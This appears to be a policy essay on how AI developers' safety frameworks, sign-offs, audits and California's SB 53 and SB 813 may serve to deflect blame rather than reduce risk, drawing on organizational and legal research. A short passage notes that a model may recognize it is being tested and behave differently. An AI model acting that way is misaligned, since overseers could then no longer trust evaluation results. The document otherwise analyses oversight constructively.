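Google DeepMind's framework once named its governance councils but now mentions only an "appropriate" governance function, which is too general for any reader to dispute. The company may have been reorganizing and not wanted to publish a new edition each time a committee changed its name. If so, it should have a current internal document that names the body and describes its powers, and product managers should be able to say which body it is. If they can't, the vague wording probably hides a gap in governance.

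A company can also hedge a conclusion so that it will look right whatever happens. OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. That wording would look right whether the model proved dangerous or harmless, because OpenAI had taken precautions without claiming that the model was dangerous. But it may simply be an accurate report of inconclusive tests, and a careful developer should act cautiously on such results.

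The best evidence that a hedge affected what the company did is that expensive safeguards followed. OpenAI's record on this is mixed, given its dispute with the Midas Project over the extra safeguards. It would help to know what result OpenAI would have counted as definitive and whether it wrote this down before testing.

Sign-offs can spread responsibility until no one seems to have made the decision. After an accident at OpenAI, the advisory group, the leaders and the board could each say they had relied on the others. But several readers may also catch a mistake that one would miss. An assessor could ask what each person checked before approving and whether the record includes dissent. If five people signed the same summary and none had read the test results, the extra signatures gave the signers more protection from blame but added little scrutiny. Anthropic's policy is fairly clear about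 who decides, since it names the two people who must approve each Risk Report.

Redactions are hard to judge because readers can't see what the company removed. Developers have good reasons to withhold instructions for making a pathogen or details that would help a thief, but they could also redact a result because it is embarrassing. The simplest check is to let an independent reader see the full and redacted versions and comment publicly, as METR has done with Anthropic's reports. It would also help to know whether reviewers suggested the cuts for security reasons or communications staff asked for them later.

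The most defensive choice may be to write nothing down. Power warned that frank opinions could go "underground". OpenAI's limits on what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with staff protect the company against rumors, but they could also give staff a reason to discuss a problem in person and keep it out of the files. There is no public evidence that staff do this. An outside reviewer could check by asking people privately what they had recommended, then looking for that advice in the documents.

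### When fear of blame is useful

Blame also makes people careful, so trying to remove it entirely would be a mistake. Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that blame can help pin down who is responsible for what. A reviewer who expects questions later may rerun a test or refuse to sign a report she hasn't read. Rothstein adds, in an article for LSE, that regulators may make sounder decisions when they know they will have to defend them.

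Hood and Rothstein found cases where procedures that may have been adopted to avoid blame also helped to manage the danger. Agencies that made joint decisions about sex offenders may have wanted to share the blame, but they also began to share information they had previously kept to themselves. Central government may have been passing on the blame for missed targets when it made local councils responsible for benzene, but the councils still had to assess their air and plan how to clean it up, and measurements were published.

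A manager's motive for creating a review board may not matter, since the same board can both deflect criticism and improve decisions. Boerbaitz points out that motives are also very hard to prove. An assessor will usually learn more by asking what a document allowed someone to decide or check.

Records that people keep for their own defense can be especially valuable to outsiders. Northfield's head of safety might write to the launch committee: "On 20 May I recommended a three-week delay. Please confirm that you have decided to go ahead." She would be protecting herself, but also warning the committee of the danger and forcing it to take responsibility. An investigator could later use her message to establish who knew what, and when.

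Her memo and the vague report both come from fear of blame, yet they have opposite effects. People who may take the blame for someone else's decision have a reason to be precise, while those who made it may prefer a record that is open to interpretation. Hood and Rothstein also found that fear of blame led organizations to behave differently depending on their position. Food companies wanted regulators to be open about how they set standards but not about how they enforced them.

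An outside reviewer could therefore check an AI developer by comparing the numbers, recommendations and names in the safety team's original advice with those in the final report. Some cuts will have good security reasons. But if the safety team gave a probability and asked for a delay, and the final report mentions only that further testing may be appropriate, someone removed what the decision-makers most needed to know.

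## Does following the procedure reduce the risk?

A company can write honest safety reports and act on them without reducing the risk, because the procedure itself may not work. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nestlé, which made a serious effort to find and stop child labor on the farms that supply its cocoa but, many years later, had not substantially reduced it. Researchers use the term means-ends decoupling for cases like this, where people follow a procedure but don't get the result they wanted from it.

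### How accountability can widen the gap

The term comes from *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012). Meyer and Rowan had described organizations that adopted policies and didn't follow them. Bromley and Powell argue that this has become harder because outsiders increasingly demand evidence that organizations do what they promise. But it is much easier to check whether a charity trained its staff than whether the training helped anyone. Organizations are therefore under pressure to carry out their policies whether or not the policies work.

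Bromley and Powell expect organizations to develop more complicated internal structures as they try to monitor and evaluate work when it is hard to tell whether that work achieves its purpose. They also expect these organizations to keep reforming themselves and often to divert resources from their core goals.

Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, studied strategic planning in a random sample of 200 charities around San Francisco, of which 93 had a plan or were writing their first. Some never put their plans into practice, and others made planning a routine that had little to do with their main purpose. Checking that these charities held their planning meetings would not have shown whether the meetings made any difference.

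AI developers show some of the signs that Bromley and Powell describe. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years, and OpenAI now has an advisory group, a board committee, two frameworks and four outside assessors. But companies learning about a new technology might look much the same. The content of the revisions is more informative than their number, because a company that is learning will change its tests and safeguards in response to what it finds, while one that is merely reforming itself will mostly rename committees and change reporting lines.

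More scrutiny could also leave less time for testing, because the few people who can test a frontier model well are probably the same people who have to answer reviewers' questions about the tests.

### Why stricter rules can miss the goal

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, went further and argued that efforts to make companies follow a policy can make the policy less effective. He illustrates this with voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label, which tell customers that a producer treats workers and the environment well. The argument applies to opaque fields, where outsiders have difficulty observing what companies do, tracing the effects or measuring the results. It has five steps:

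1. Outsiders can't see what happens on a distant farm, so a producer can use the label and ignore the rules. Even a willing producer may not know how to comply.
2. The people who run the standard respond with specific rules that are the same for everyone, strong rewards and penalties, and training in approved methods.
3. More producers comply.
4. But problems like poverty have many interacting causes, which differ from place to place. A uniform rule deals with one cause and may make another worse.
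5. Producers who know a better local solution can't use it, because it would break the rules.

Fairtrade's ban on child labor is one of Wijen's examples. According to critics of the scheme, many small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce their families' income and so make their children less likely to go to school. Wijen suggests that in very poor regions it might be better to limit children's hours and tasks and require employers to provide schooling.

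Wijen's article offers a theory with illustrations but no new data. Other evidence suggests that the trade-off isn't universal. In Gujarat, strict and uniform audits made factories cleaner. The auditors there measured the pollution itself, which fits Wijen's view that the problem is smaller where results are easy to measure. The chemical industry's audits checked management systems instead and had no clear effect.

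AI safety is usually closer to the chemical industry's case, since nobody can count prevented attacks. If a regulator required every developer to run the same 50 tests before each release, anyone could check compliance, and careless developers would have to do at least some testing. But the tests would become outdated as models changed, and staff who had thought of a better test would have to finish the old ones first. Anthropic's arguments about risk avoid this problem but are harder to check than fixed safeguards.

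Wijen thinks that people who design standards can reduce the trade-off but not remove it. He has three suggestions:

- Work out a rule's side effects in advance, using scenarios or simulations.
- Select and train companies that share the standard's goals, since they need fewer rules. Wijen concedes that it would be naive to expect companies that join purely for gain to become true believers.
- Combine a few universal principles with separate standards for different settings. For AI, every developer could have to delay a release while a reviewer's request for more testing is open, while specialists in biology and cybersecurity set and revise the tests in their own fields.

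Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object that Wijen uses one name for two unrelated problems. When a company ignores its own policy, the issue is whether outsiders, who can monitor and penalize it, still accept it as legitimate. When a company follows a policy that doesn't work, the problem is technical. Haack and Schoeneborn also think Wijen's account is too static, because companies and their critics keep renegotiating the goals, and a company that makes a public promise may later feel bound to keep it.

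The distinction matters in practice, although the argument about names matters mostly to theorists. Better enforcement helps if a developer skipped its tests, but if it ran poor tests faithfully, enforcement will only produce more poor tests. The point about shifting goals is weaker for catastrophic risks. Companies and critics can reasonably disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they hardly need to negotiate over whether thousands of deaths would be a bad result.

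### Companies that adapted their procedures

Athanasopoulou and colleagues studied how companies can address means-ends decoupling. They used 81 interviews and 70 documents to compare two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, all under similar outside pressure to behave responsibly. They judged whether a project had worked by what managers thought and what the people it was supposed to help, or groups speaking for them, had said. The water utility and one of the mining companies did well, and the other two did badly.

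The successful companies experimented, adapting their practices to what they found in each place where they worked. The unsuccessful ones gathered information from across the company to make their practices consistent. Experimenting was also more common where many staff were involved and managers were confident that social responsibility was good for business. Crilly and colleagues had found something similar among companies that carried out their policies thoroughly.

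The sample includes only four companies, and the results depend partly on people's perceptions. A company whose projects are going well may also find it easier to experiment. Most research on this type of decoupling concerns social and environmental standards, so applying it to AI requires some extrapolation. But Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, argue that joint research and development projects are opaque in much the same way. They cite a consortium that missed its goal even though its partners had committed substantial resources.

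Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find experiments harder to evaluate than consistent rules. A developer that keeps changing its safety tests may be learning from its mistakes or looking for tests that its models will pass.

### From a test to reduced harm

A safety framework reduces harm only if its tests reveal what the model can do, its thresholds are low enough to catch dangerous models, its safeguards stop people from using the dangerous ability, and those people cannot get the same help elsewhere.

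Testers can prove that a model has an ability, but proving that it lacks one is much harder, because they may not have drawn out its best performance. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

Thresholds depend on facts about people as well as models. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training. A model's exam score can't establish this without evidence of what such people manage to do with the model.

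Safeguards have to work against attacks the developer hasn't thought of, and attackers can keep trying for months after release. Even a perfect safeguard on one model may send people to a competitor's model. If an internet search would have helped them just as much, the safeguard doesn't reduce the risk.

Small weaknesses at each step compound quickly. Suppose the tests at Northfield, the invented developer, reveal the dangerous abilities of four in five dangerous models. Its thresholds catch four in five of those models, its safeguards stop four in five attempts to misuse them, and half of the people stopped give up rather than go elsewhere. Even if Northfield followed its procedure perfectly, it would prevent only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 of the harm, or about 26 percent.

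If staff followed the procedure only nine times out of ten, the figure would be 23 percent, so perfect compliance would add only 3 percentage points. If Northfield instead persuaded its competitors to adopt similar safeguards, and four in five people gave up as a result, perfect compliance could prevent 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but a company could in the same way follow its procedure every time and still leave most of the danger in place.

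### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models also help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

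The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

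Hong and colleagues suggest why strong test scores didn't lead to more practical success. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect advice on one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

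A developer that relied on written tests might therefore have overestimated how much these models would help a beginner. That error is on the safe side, but tests may not always err in that direction. A model could do badly on a written test and still be useful to someone who knew how to question it.

The trial is also weak evidence that AI gives no help. Its designers expected far more people to finish, so it was too small. If AI had doubled a participant's odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, so a company shouldn't cite it as proof that its current models are harmless.

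A similar trial could test safeguards directly. If AI clearly helped one group, the researchers could add another group that used the same models with their filters on, and measure how much the filters reduced that help.

### Whether frameworks claim too much

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers write as though they understood the dangers much better than they do. They wrote the essay for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views are their own. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025.

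Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that the frameworks treat a model's test results as its true abilities. For example, Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when it could only know which models it had assessed as posing them. A company that forgets this difference will have no plan for a dangerous model that passed its tests. Mature industries, they write, instead assume that "we have probably missed something important" and prepare for it.

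They also found that none of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or described how it would put a probability on that risk. By comparison, NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt.

The criticism of the tests is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the essay's view that superhuman AI would most likely lead to disaster. The demand for numbers is harder to meet. Engineers can test a rocket part many times, but any figure for the chance that a developer has overlooked a whole type of danger would be mostly guesswork. Collman and colleagues reply that others can criticize a published guess. That is a fair answer, though a company under pressure to release a model would be tempted to guess low.

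Developers can respond that they should revise their thresholds as they learn more. In the policy that Collman and colleagues reviewed, Anthropic said it expected to keep refining its framework in response to future risks. Wijen quotes a similar argument from environmental governance research that fixed rules "place too much confidence in the current state of knowledge".

In the biology trial, growing cells was much easier for beginners than the researchers had expected, and the other core tasks were much harder. A company whose thresholds relied on those expectations would have set some too high and others too low, and would have had good reason to change them.

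But a company that is free to revise its thresholds can also move one just as a model is about to cross it, so the timing of a change matters. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success on one task after their trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favor a particular result. OpenAI had no such protection against bias when it clarified its rule on misalignment safeguards in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex. A company's revisions deserve more trust if it makes them before it has results for the next model, publishes the evidence behind them, and sometimes makes its thresholds stricter.

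### Judging a procedure when nothing has happened

A developer's record of avoiding catastrophe is weak evidence that its procedure works. If it has released 30 models without a disaster, the risk could still be almost 10 percent per release, because a company running that risk would get through all 30 safely about one time in 20. To rule out a risk of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 safe releases. These figures assume that every release is equally risky, but newer models may well be more dangerous.

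Near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't, happen more often than disasters and so provide more to learn from. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry uses them. Companies distinguish known risks, which they have formally documented, from unknown ones, which the organization did not expect, even if some employee did. After an incident or near miss, investigators try to turn any unknown risk into a known one, and managers must then either plan how to reduce it or explicitly accept it.

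An AI developer could record a near miss when, for example, a dangerous request gets past one filter and only a second filter stops it. Simply counting near misses would penalize companies that look harder for them, so it would be better to ask how many involved a risk the company hadn't listed, and whether the same cause recurred after the company said it had fixed it.

Recording predictions before a trial is another way to check a company's understanding. Before the results of the biology trial were known, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Their predictions were much too high for both groups and wrong about which would do better. Because they had given numbers beforehand, they could not claim afterwards to have expected the result.

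Before testing a model, a developer could record the score it expects and the score that would delay the release. Before a launch, it could predict how many people will get past its safeguards in the first month. If its models are repeatedly more capable than it predicted, it should lower its thresholds without waiting for an accident.

Independent replication guards against results that depend on luck or on one team's methods. The biology trial took place at a single site. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the board that authorized publication, although funders had no authority over the design. It would be useful for a team with different funding to repeat the trial with current models, though these facts don't suggest that the original results are wrong.

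To replicate an AI developer's result, a second team should get the same model and the same question, design its own test, and finish before it sees the first team's answer. Having an outsider read the company's report isn't enough. Graders on both teams could also work without knowing which model produced the answers or what score would delay the launch, just as the staff who assessed samples in the biology trial didn't know which group each sample came from. If the two teams still disagreed about whether the model had crossed a threshold, the company would have good reason to apply the stricter safeguards until it found out why.

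## Will courts and regulators accept the procedure as proof?

A procedure that does little to reduce a danger can still help a company in court. Suppose someone uses a model from Northfield, the invented developer, to make a weapon, and the victims' families sue. Northfield's lawyers would show the judge the company's framework, the reviewers' forty-page report and the head of safety's signed reply. The judge might ask whether the review could have delayed the launch, or might accept the documents as proof that Northfield had been careful. If the judge accepted them, other developers would learn that documents are enough to show a court they were careful.

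The sociologist Lauren Edelman called the process behind this second outcome legal endogeneity. She argued that the legal meaning of compliance comes from the organizations that the law regulates.

### How employers came to define compliance

Edelman developed the theory by studying American laws against discrimination at work. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, describe a process with four steps:

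1. Legislators pass an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers, but neither it nor the related statutes required any particular office or procedure.
2. Organizations create structures that signal compliance. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal rules for disciplining staff.
3. Professionals spread these structures. Employment lawyers assure their clients that the structures will protect them from lawsuits, and later make the same argument to judges. Even employees and their lawyers may come to believe that an employer with a grievance procedure has obeyed the law, or would be too expensive to challenge.
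4. Judges begin to treat the structures as compliance. Most federal judges have held senior positions in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they already know how managers see the law.

The rulings then make employers more confident that a weak procedure will protect them, so they have less reason to adopt a strong one. The goal can also change, as when managers recast the fight against discrimination as the management of diversity, which could include differences in dress style as well as race.

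Meyer and Rowan argued that outsiders accept formal structure because they don't look at it closely. Edelman's theory is more worrying in one respect, because it applies to judges, whose job is to look closely.

### Reference, relevance and deference

A judge can mention a procedure without being fooled by it. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, therefore separated three things that judges do, each going further than the one before:

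- Reference. The judge mentions the structure in the opinion.
- Relevance. The judge treats the structure as bearing on whether the employer discriminated.
- Deference. The judge infers from the structure that the employer did not discriminate, without examining whether the structure was any good.

A judge in a case about Northfield would be making a reference to the company's review by writing that the company reviews its models before release. The judge would be treating the review as relevant by writing that it helps to show whether Northfield took reasonable care, which is sensible because a real review is good evidence of care. The judge would be deferring to the review by concluding from its existence that Northfield took reasonable care, without asking whether the launch committee ever saw the report.

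### What judges did in 1,024 cases

Edelman and her colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 opinions from federal trial and appeals courts between 1965 and 1999. They took every fiftieth eligible opinion from a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judge treated 45 kinds of structure, from antidiscrimination policies and employee handbooks to layoff plans.

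The students coded an opinion as deferential in three situations, which Krieger and colleagues illustrate with real cases.

In the first, the judge never considered whether the structure was adequate. A hospital said it had dismissed a man as part of a workforce reduction, though he was the only person it dismissed. The personnel director had told him using the grievance procedure would be "useless". An appeals court still noted that he hadn't used the procedure, treated its existence as evidence for the hospital, and overturned a finding of race discrimination.

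In the second, the judge called the structure adequate but described facts that showed it was not. One employer used a formal rating system to choose whom to lay off, and had gone back and changed the system. The plaintiff pointed to white colleagues in a similar position whom the employer had treated better. The court dismissed both facts as irrelevant.

In the third case, the judge admitted that the employer's policy was flawed and relied on it anyway. A woman who accused her supervisor of harassment showed that the policy required her to report it first to that same supervisor and did not protect her from retaliation. The court ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

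Judges who examined a structure did not always rule for the employee. One court reviewed how a school district had disciplined a teacher, found that the district had followed its process properly, and ruled for the district. Another considered a power company that had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against nepotism. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and it ruled for the woman. Neither ruling counts as deference, because both judges checked how the employer had applied its own rules.

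Trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. Appeals court judges did not defer in any opinion in the sample before 1980, but they did in almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

According to Edelman and colleagues, judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intentions. They deferred more often in cases about intentional unequal treatment than in cases about a hostile workplace, even though the Supreme Court had given employers' harassment policies a formal role in the latter in 1998.

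The figures probably understate how often judges accepted poor structures, because a judge who looked at a policy only briefly, or examined it and got it wrong, did not count as deferring. But the sample contains only written opinions, and most discrimination complaints never lead to one. It also ends in 1999, so it can't show what judges do now.

### Employers' chances of winning

Krieger and colleagues used the same opinions to study who won. Employees won at least part of their case in 43 percent of the opinions. After controlling for factors such as the type of claim, the court and the year, the researchers estimated that each structure to which a judge deferred cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. An employee who would otherwise have had an even chance would have a 25 percent chance if the judge deferred to one structure and a 10 percent chance if the judge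 deferred to two.

When a judge examined an employer's structure and found it adequate, the employee's odds of winning fell by about 70 percent, only slightly more than when the judge deferred to a structure without examining it. Judges deferred in this way to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

The link between deference and employer victories remained when the researchers controlled for judges' politics and when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger for liberal judges. These results don't fit well with the idea that conservative judges had already decided for the employer and were citing its policies as an excuse. Liberal judges normally favored employees more than conservative judges did, but this difference disappeared as they deferred to more structures. Krieger and colleagues think liberal judges may be more impressed by the trappings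 of due process.

The researchers also looked at 450 opinions in which an employer accused of intentional discrimination had asked to win without a trial. Judges deciding such a request may not draw inferences against the employee, but deferring to the employer's procedures requires them to. The link was just as strong in these opinions. Krieger and colleagues suggest that judges often don't notice they are making an inference, because a formal procedure makes an employer seem fair before they have thought about it. They cite experiments in which descriptions of diversity programs led white people and men to see a fictional company as fair even when the facts showed that it had disadvantaged women and minorities.

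The study still can't show that deference caused employers to win, and Krieger and colleagues don't claim that it does. A judge may have reached a decision on other grounds and mentioned the procedure afterwards. Or the employee's evidence on the rest of the claim may have been so weak that the judge saw little need to examine the grievance procedure. The two studies also use the same opinions, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

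Krieger and colleagues reply that the direction of causation doesn't matter much for the theory, because other employers and their lawyers read the rulings, see that companies with untested procedures won, and conclude that an untested procedure is enough. This is persuasive as an account of what employers learn. But the direction of causation matters more for anyone who wants to change the outcome, because telling judges to examine procedures more closely would help few employees if the judges had other reasons for ruling against them.

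### Whether better laws could prevent it

Edelman brought her theory together in a 2016 book, *Working Law*. A commentary on it, *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), suggests further research on when symbolic structures might be effective, how power affects which symbols of compliance become accepted, and whether legal reforms can limit the effects of endogeneity.

In the diversity research, committees and full-time staff did much better than training. A judge who gives an employer the same credit for any of these rewards ineffective programs as much as useful ones, and employers who understand this have little reason to pay for the useful ones.

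Companies usually prefer a safety structure that leaves managers free to decide, and they have more money to promote it than the people it is supposed to protect. AI developers' frameworks more often provide for oversight than for a halt, so a court that took common practice as its standard would expect oversight but not necessarily the power to stop a release.

The third question is the most important for AI, because legislators are still writing the rules and can decide whether a company must show that its procedure works.

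### Privacy and AI ethics

Technology companies have already been through something similar with privacy. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarizes the law professor Ari Waldman's argument that companies' privacy programs had become largely symbolic. Companies appointed privacy officers and produced extensive documentation, but kept privacy staff away from product decisions and prioritized features that made money. The emphasis on procedures, with few requirements about results, left users poorly protected. In Waldman's view, even committed privacy staff ended up serving their employers' interest in collecting data.

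Ahlawat and her colleagues then interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the past three years. They asked separately whether these people had established new practices and whether those practices had changed any products.

The ethics staff had some success with the first. They added steps to the release process, standardized documentation and built tools that other teams could reuse. But these practices often had little effect on the direction of products. Like the ethics workers Ali and her colleagues interviewed, the staff had no authority over the products and clashed with product teams over deadlines. They also found it hard to explain harms that hadn't happened yet.

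Product teams listened most when the ethics staff presented a change as a response to regulation or a way to improve quality. This limited what the staff could ask for, because they had few persuasive arguments when a harm was neither illegal nor a defect that customers would notice. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics".

The interviews can't show how common this is, and ethics staff may not know about every change they influenced. But the interviews suggest that the law's content affects companies well before any case reaches court. If staff have to justify their requests by pointing to the law, a law that requires only a procedure will help them get one, but they could ask for much more if it required results. Ahlawat and colleagues think future regulation might close some of the gap.

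### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) imposes its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance.

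Legislators openly took this idea from the industry. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. It adopted the industry's practice deliberately and in a single statute, whereas judges in employment law adopted companies' structures gradually and perhaps without noticing.

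SB 53 requires a company to have a safety framework and follow it, but sets no maximum level of risk and no minimum standard for safety tests. A company could probably comply with a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, as long as it described the threshold and kept its word. OpenAI could be penalized for breaking its promise to publish test results, but its promise of outside stress tests is worded so loosely that it would be almost impossible to violate.

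The law does not require an audit either. A framework must explain the company's approach to using outside assessors. By the time the company releases a new model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but apparently it could report that they weren't involved at all.

Several other provisions could help the state look behind the paperwork:

- A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. If managers praised a safety review that they knew couldn't delay a launch, the state might have a case even though the review took place.
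- A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation or a serious danger to the state's attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. It must also have an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses.
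- Companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 doesn't tell the office that receives them to judge whether the assessments are sound, though the office must review reports of critical safety incidents. If the office simply files the summaries, it will be accepting the assessments without checking them, much as a deferential judge would.

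Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company subject to the main duties. A company might decide that breaking its framework to release a profitable model is worth one penalty, though it might also face several penalties and a lot of bad publicity.

### What an audit is worth in court

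A second law, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by the start of 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 9, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The agency must consider existing standards, including those from AI companies, and consult working groups made up partly of engineers from competing companies.

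Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors. If they do, they may pay the auditor directly at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The auditor must be free of the company's control, and the agency has to create procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest. A ban on fees that depend on the findings would not have fixed the factory audits in Gujarat, because auditors there also wanted to be hired again.

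A provision near the end of the law matters most for legal endogeneity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a completed audit to one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In Edelman's terms, legislators have required courts to treat the audit as relevant but ruled out automatic deference to it.

That still leaves judges a lot of freedom, because the sentence refers only to whether an audit took place, not to what the auditor found. A careful judge would want to read the findings and know whether the company acted on them, but a busy one could give the company credit just for having had an audit. In the employment cases, judges often went from treating a procedure as relevant to deferring to it, though no statute required them to.

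An earlier version of SB 813 seems to have been more generous to developers. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a bill under which certification could create a legal presumption protecting developers in civil cases. The victims' families would then have had to overcome that presumption, not just dispute how much an audit proved. Legislators dropped the presumption, which shows that they can limit deference to certification.

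On the same day, Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry could help a judge identify an auditor with a history of poor work, but being listed could also become another credential that people accept without further checks.

| | SB 53 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
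| Who writes the standard? | Each developer, on subjects that the law lists | A state agency, after considering existing standards and consulting working groups that include AI company engineers |
| Does the company have to show that its procedure works? | No, only that it has a framework and follows it | No, because audits are voluntary; how demanding they are will depend on the standards |
| Who checks? | The attorney general, who can sue | An auditor that the company can choose and pay |
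| Does passing provide a legal defense? | None, and duties under other laws still apply | An audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

The European Union's AI Act goes further towards a formal presumption of compliance. Under the text adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Once official European standards exist, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. A developer that uses neither must show the European Commission in some other way that it complies.

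A presumption can be useful because it gives companies a reason to meet a demanding standard and spares regulators from having to examine every company from scratch. But companies may help write a weak standard and then receive legal protection for meeting it. A presumption therefore deserves about as much trust as the evidence that its standard reduces harm, and there is still little such evidence for AI.

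### The case for borrowing from industry

Legislators who copy existing practice can act sooner. If California had waited for scientists to agree on how to measure catastrophic risk, it might have had no law for years. By requiring companies to follow their own frameworks, it could rely on work they had already done, and the rules can improve as companies learn more. This approach also avoids the problem Wijen described, in which a fixed rule stops people from using a better solution.

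SB 53 also turned voluntary promises into legal duties. An AI developer that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty, and one that makes a material change to it must justify the change publicly. xAI made such a change in 2025, when it replaced "would" with "may", but did not have to explain it. Employment law had no equivalent. An employer did not break the law merely by ignoring its own grievance procedure, and judges gave employers credit for their policies even when their practice differed.

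Yew and Judge (2025) are more suspicious. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, they argue that companies use safety practices such as model evaluations to steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In 2023, for example, OpenAI told the American government that it should help develop the "nascent" methods of evaluating AI. The following year, Dario Amodei likewise wrote in Anthropic's response to an earlier Californian bill that the science was too new for legislators to be very prescriptive.

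Both companies may have been right about the science. Yew and Judge accept that a practice can influence the law in a company's favor and still protect people, and they don't claim that evaluations are useless. Their argument is about what happens when lawmakers depend on companies for technical advice, and they don't measure how strict the laws would otherwise have been. SB 53 fits their account because California adopted the industry's idea and let each company set its own thresholds, though it fits less well now that following a framework is no longer voluntary.

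The two sides are partly talking about different stages of regulation. Borrowing from industry is a good way to start, but it becomes a problem if legislators never ask whether the borrowed procedures work. Penalties may also encourage developers to word their frameworks more vaguely, so later editions are worth watching. If the wording becomes vaguer, the law will have made some promises more binding but discouraged developers from making others.

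### Will judges defer to AI developers?

Courts and regulators deferring to AI developers' safety procedures is still a prediction. No judge is known to have accepted a safety framework as proof that a developer had been careful, and no developer is known to have been penalized under SB 53.

Judges will often have to rule on things that are hard to observe, such as whether managers took a warning seriously or whether a test was good enough. Judges in employment cases were most likely to defer under these conditions. The technical evidence will also be harder to understand than a grievance procedure, and a judge who can't evaluate a test for biological misuse may be glad to rely on a qualified auditor's evaluation.

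Much will depend on who brings the case. Judges may defer less to a developer when the state sues under SB 53, because an attorney general has investigators and lawyers. In the employment study, employees backed by the government or a public interest group won more often, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how judges had treated the employer's structures. Individuals who sue over harm will usually have much less money than the developer and no access to its records.

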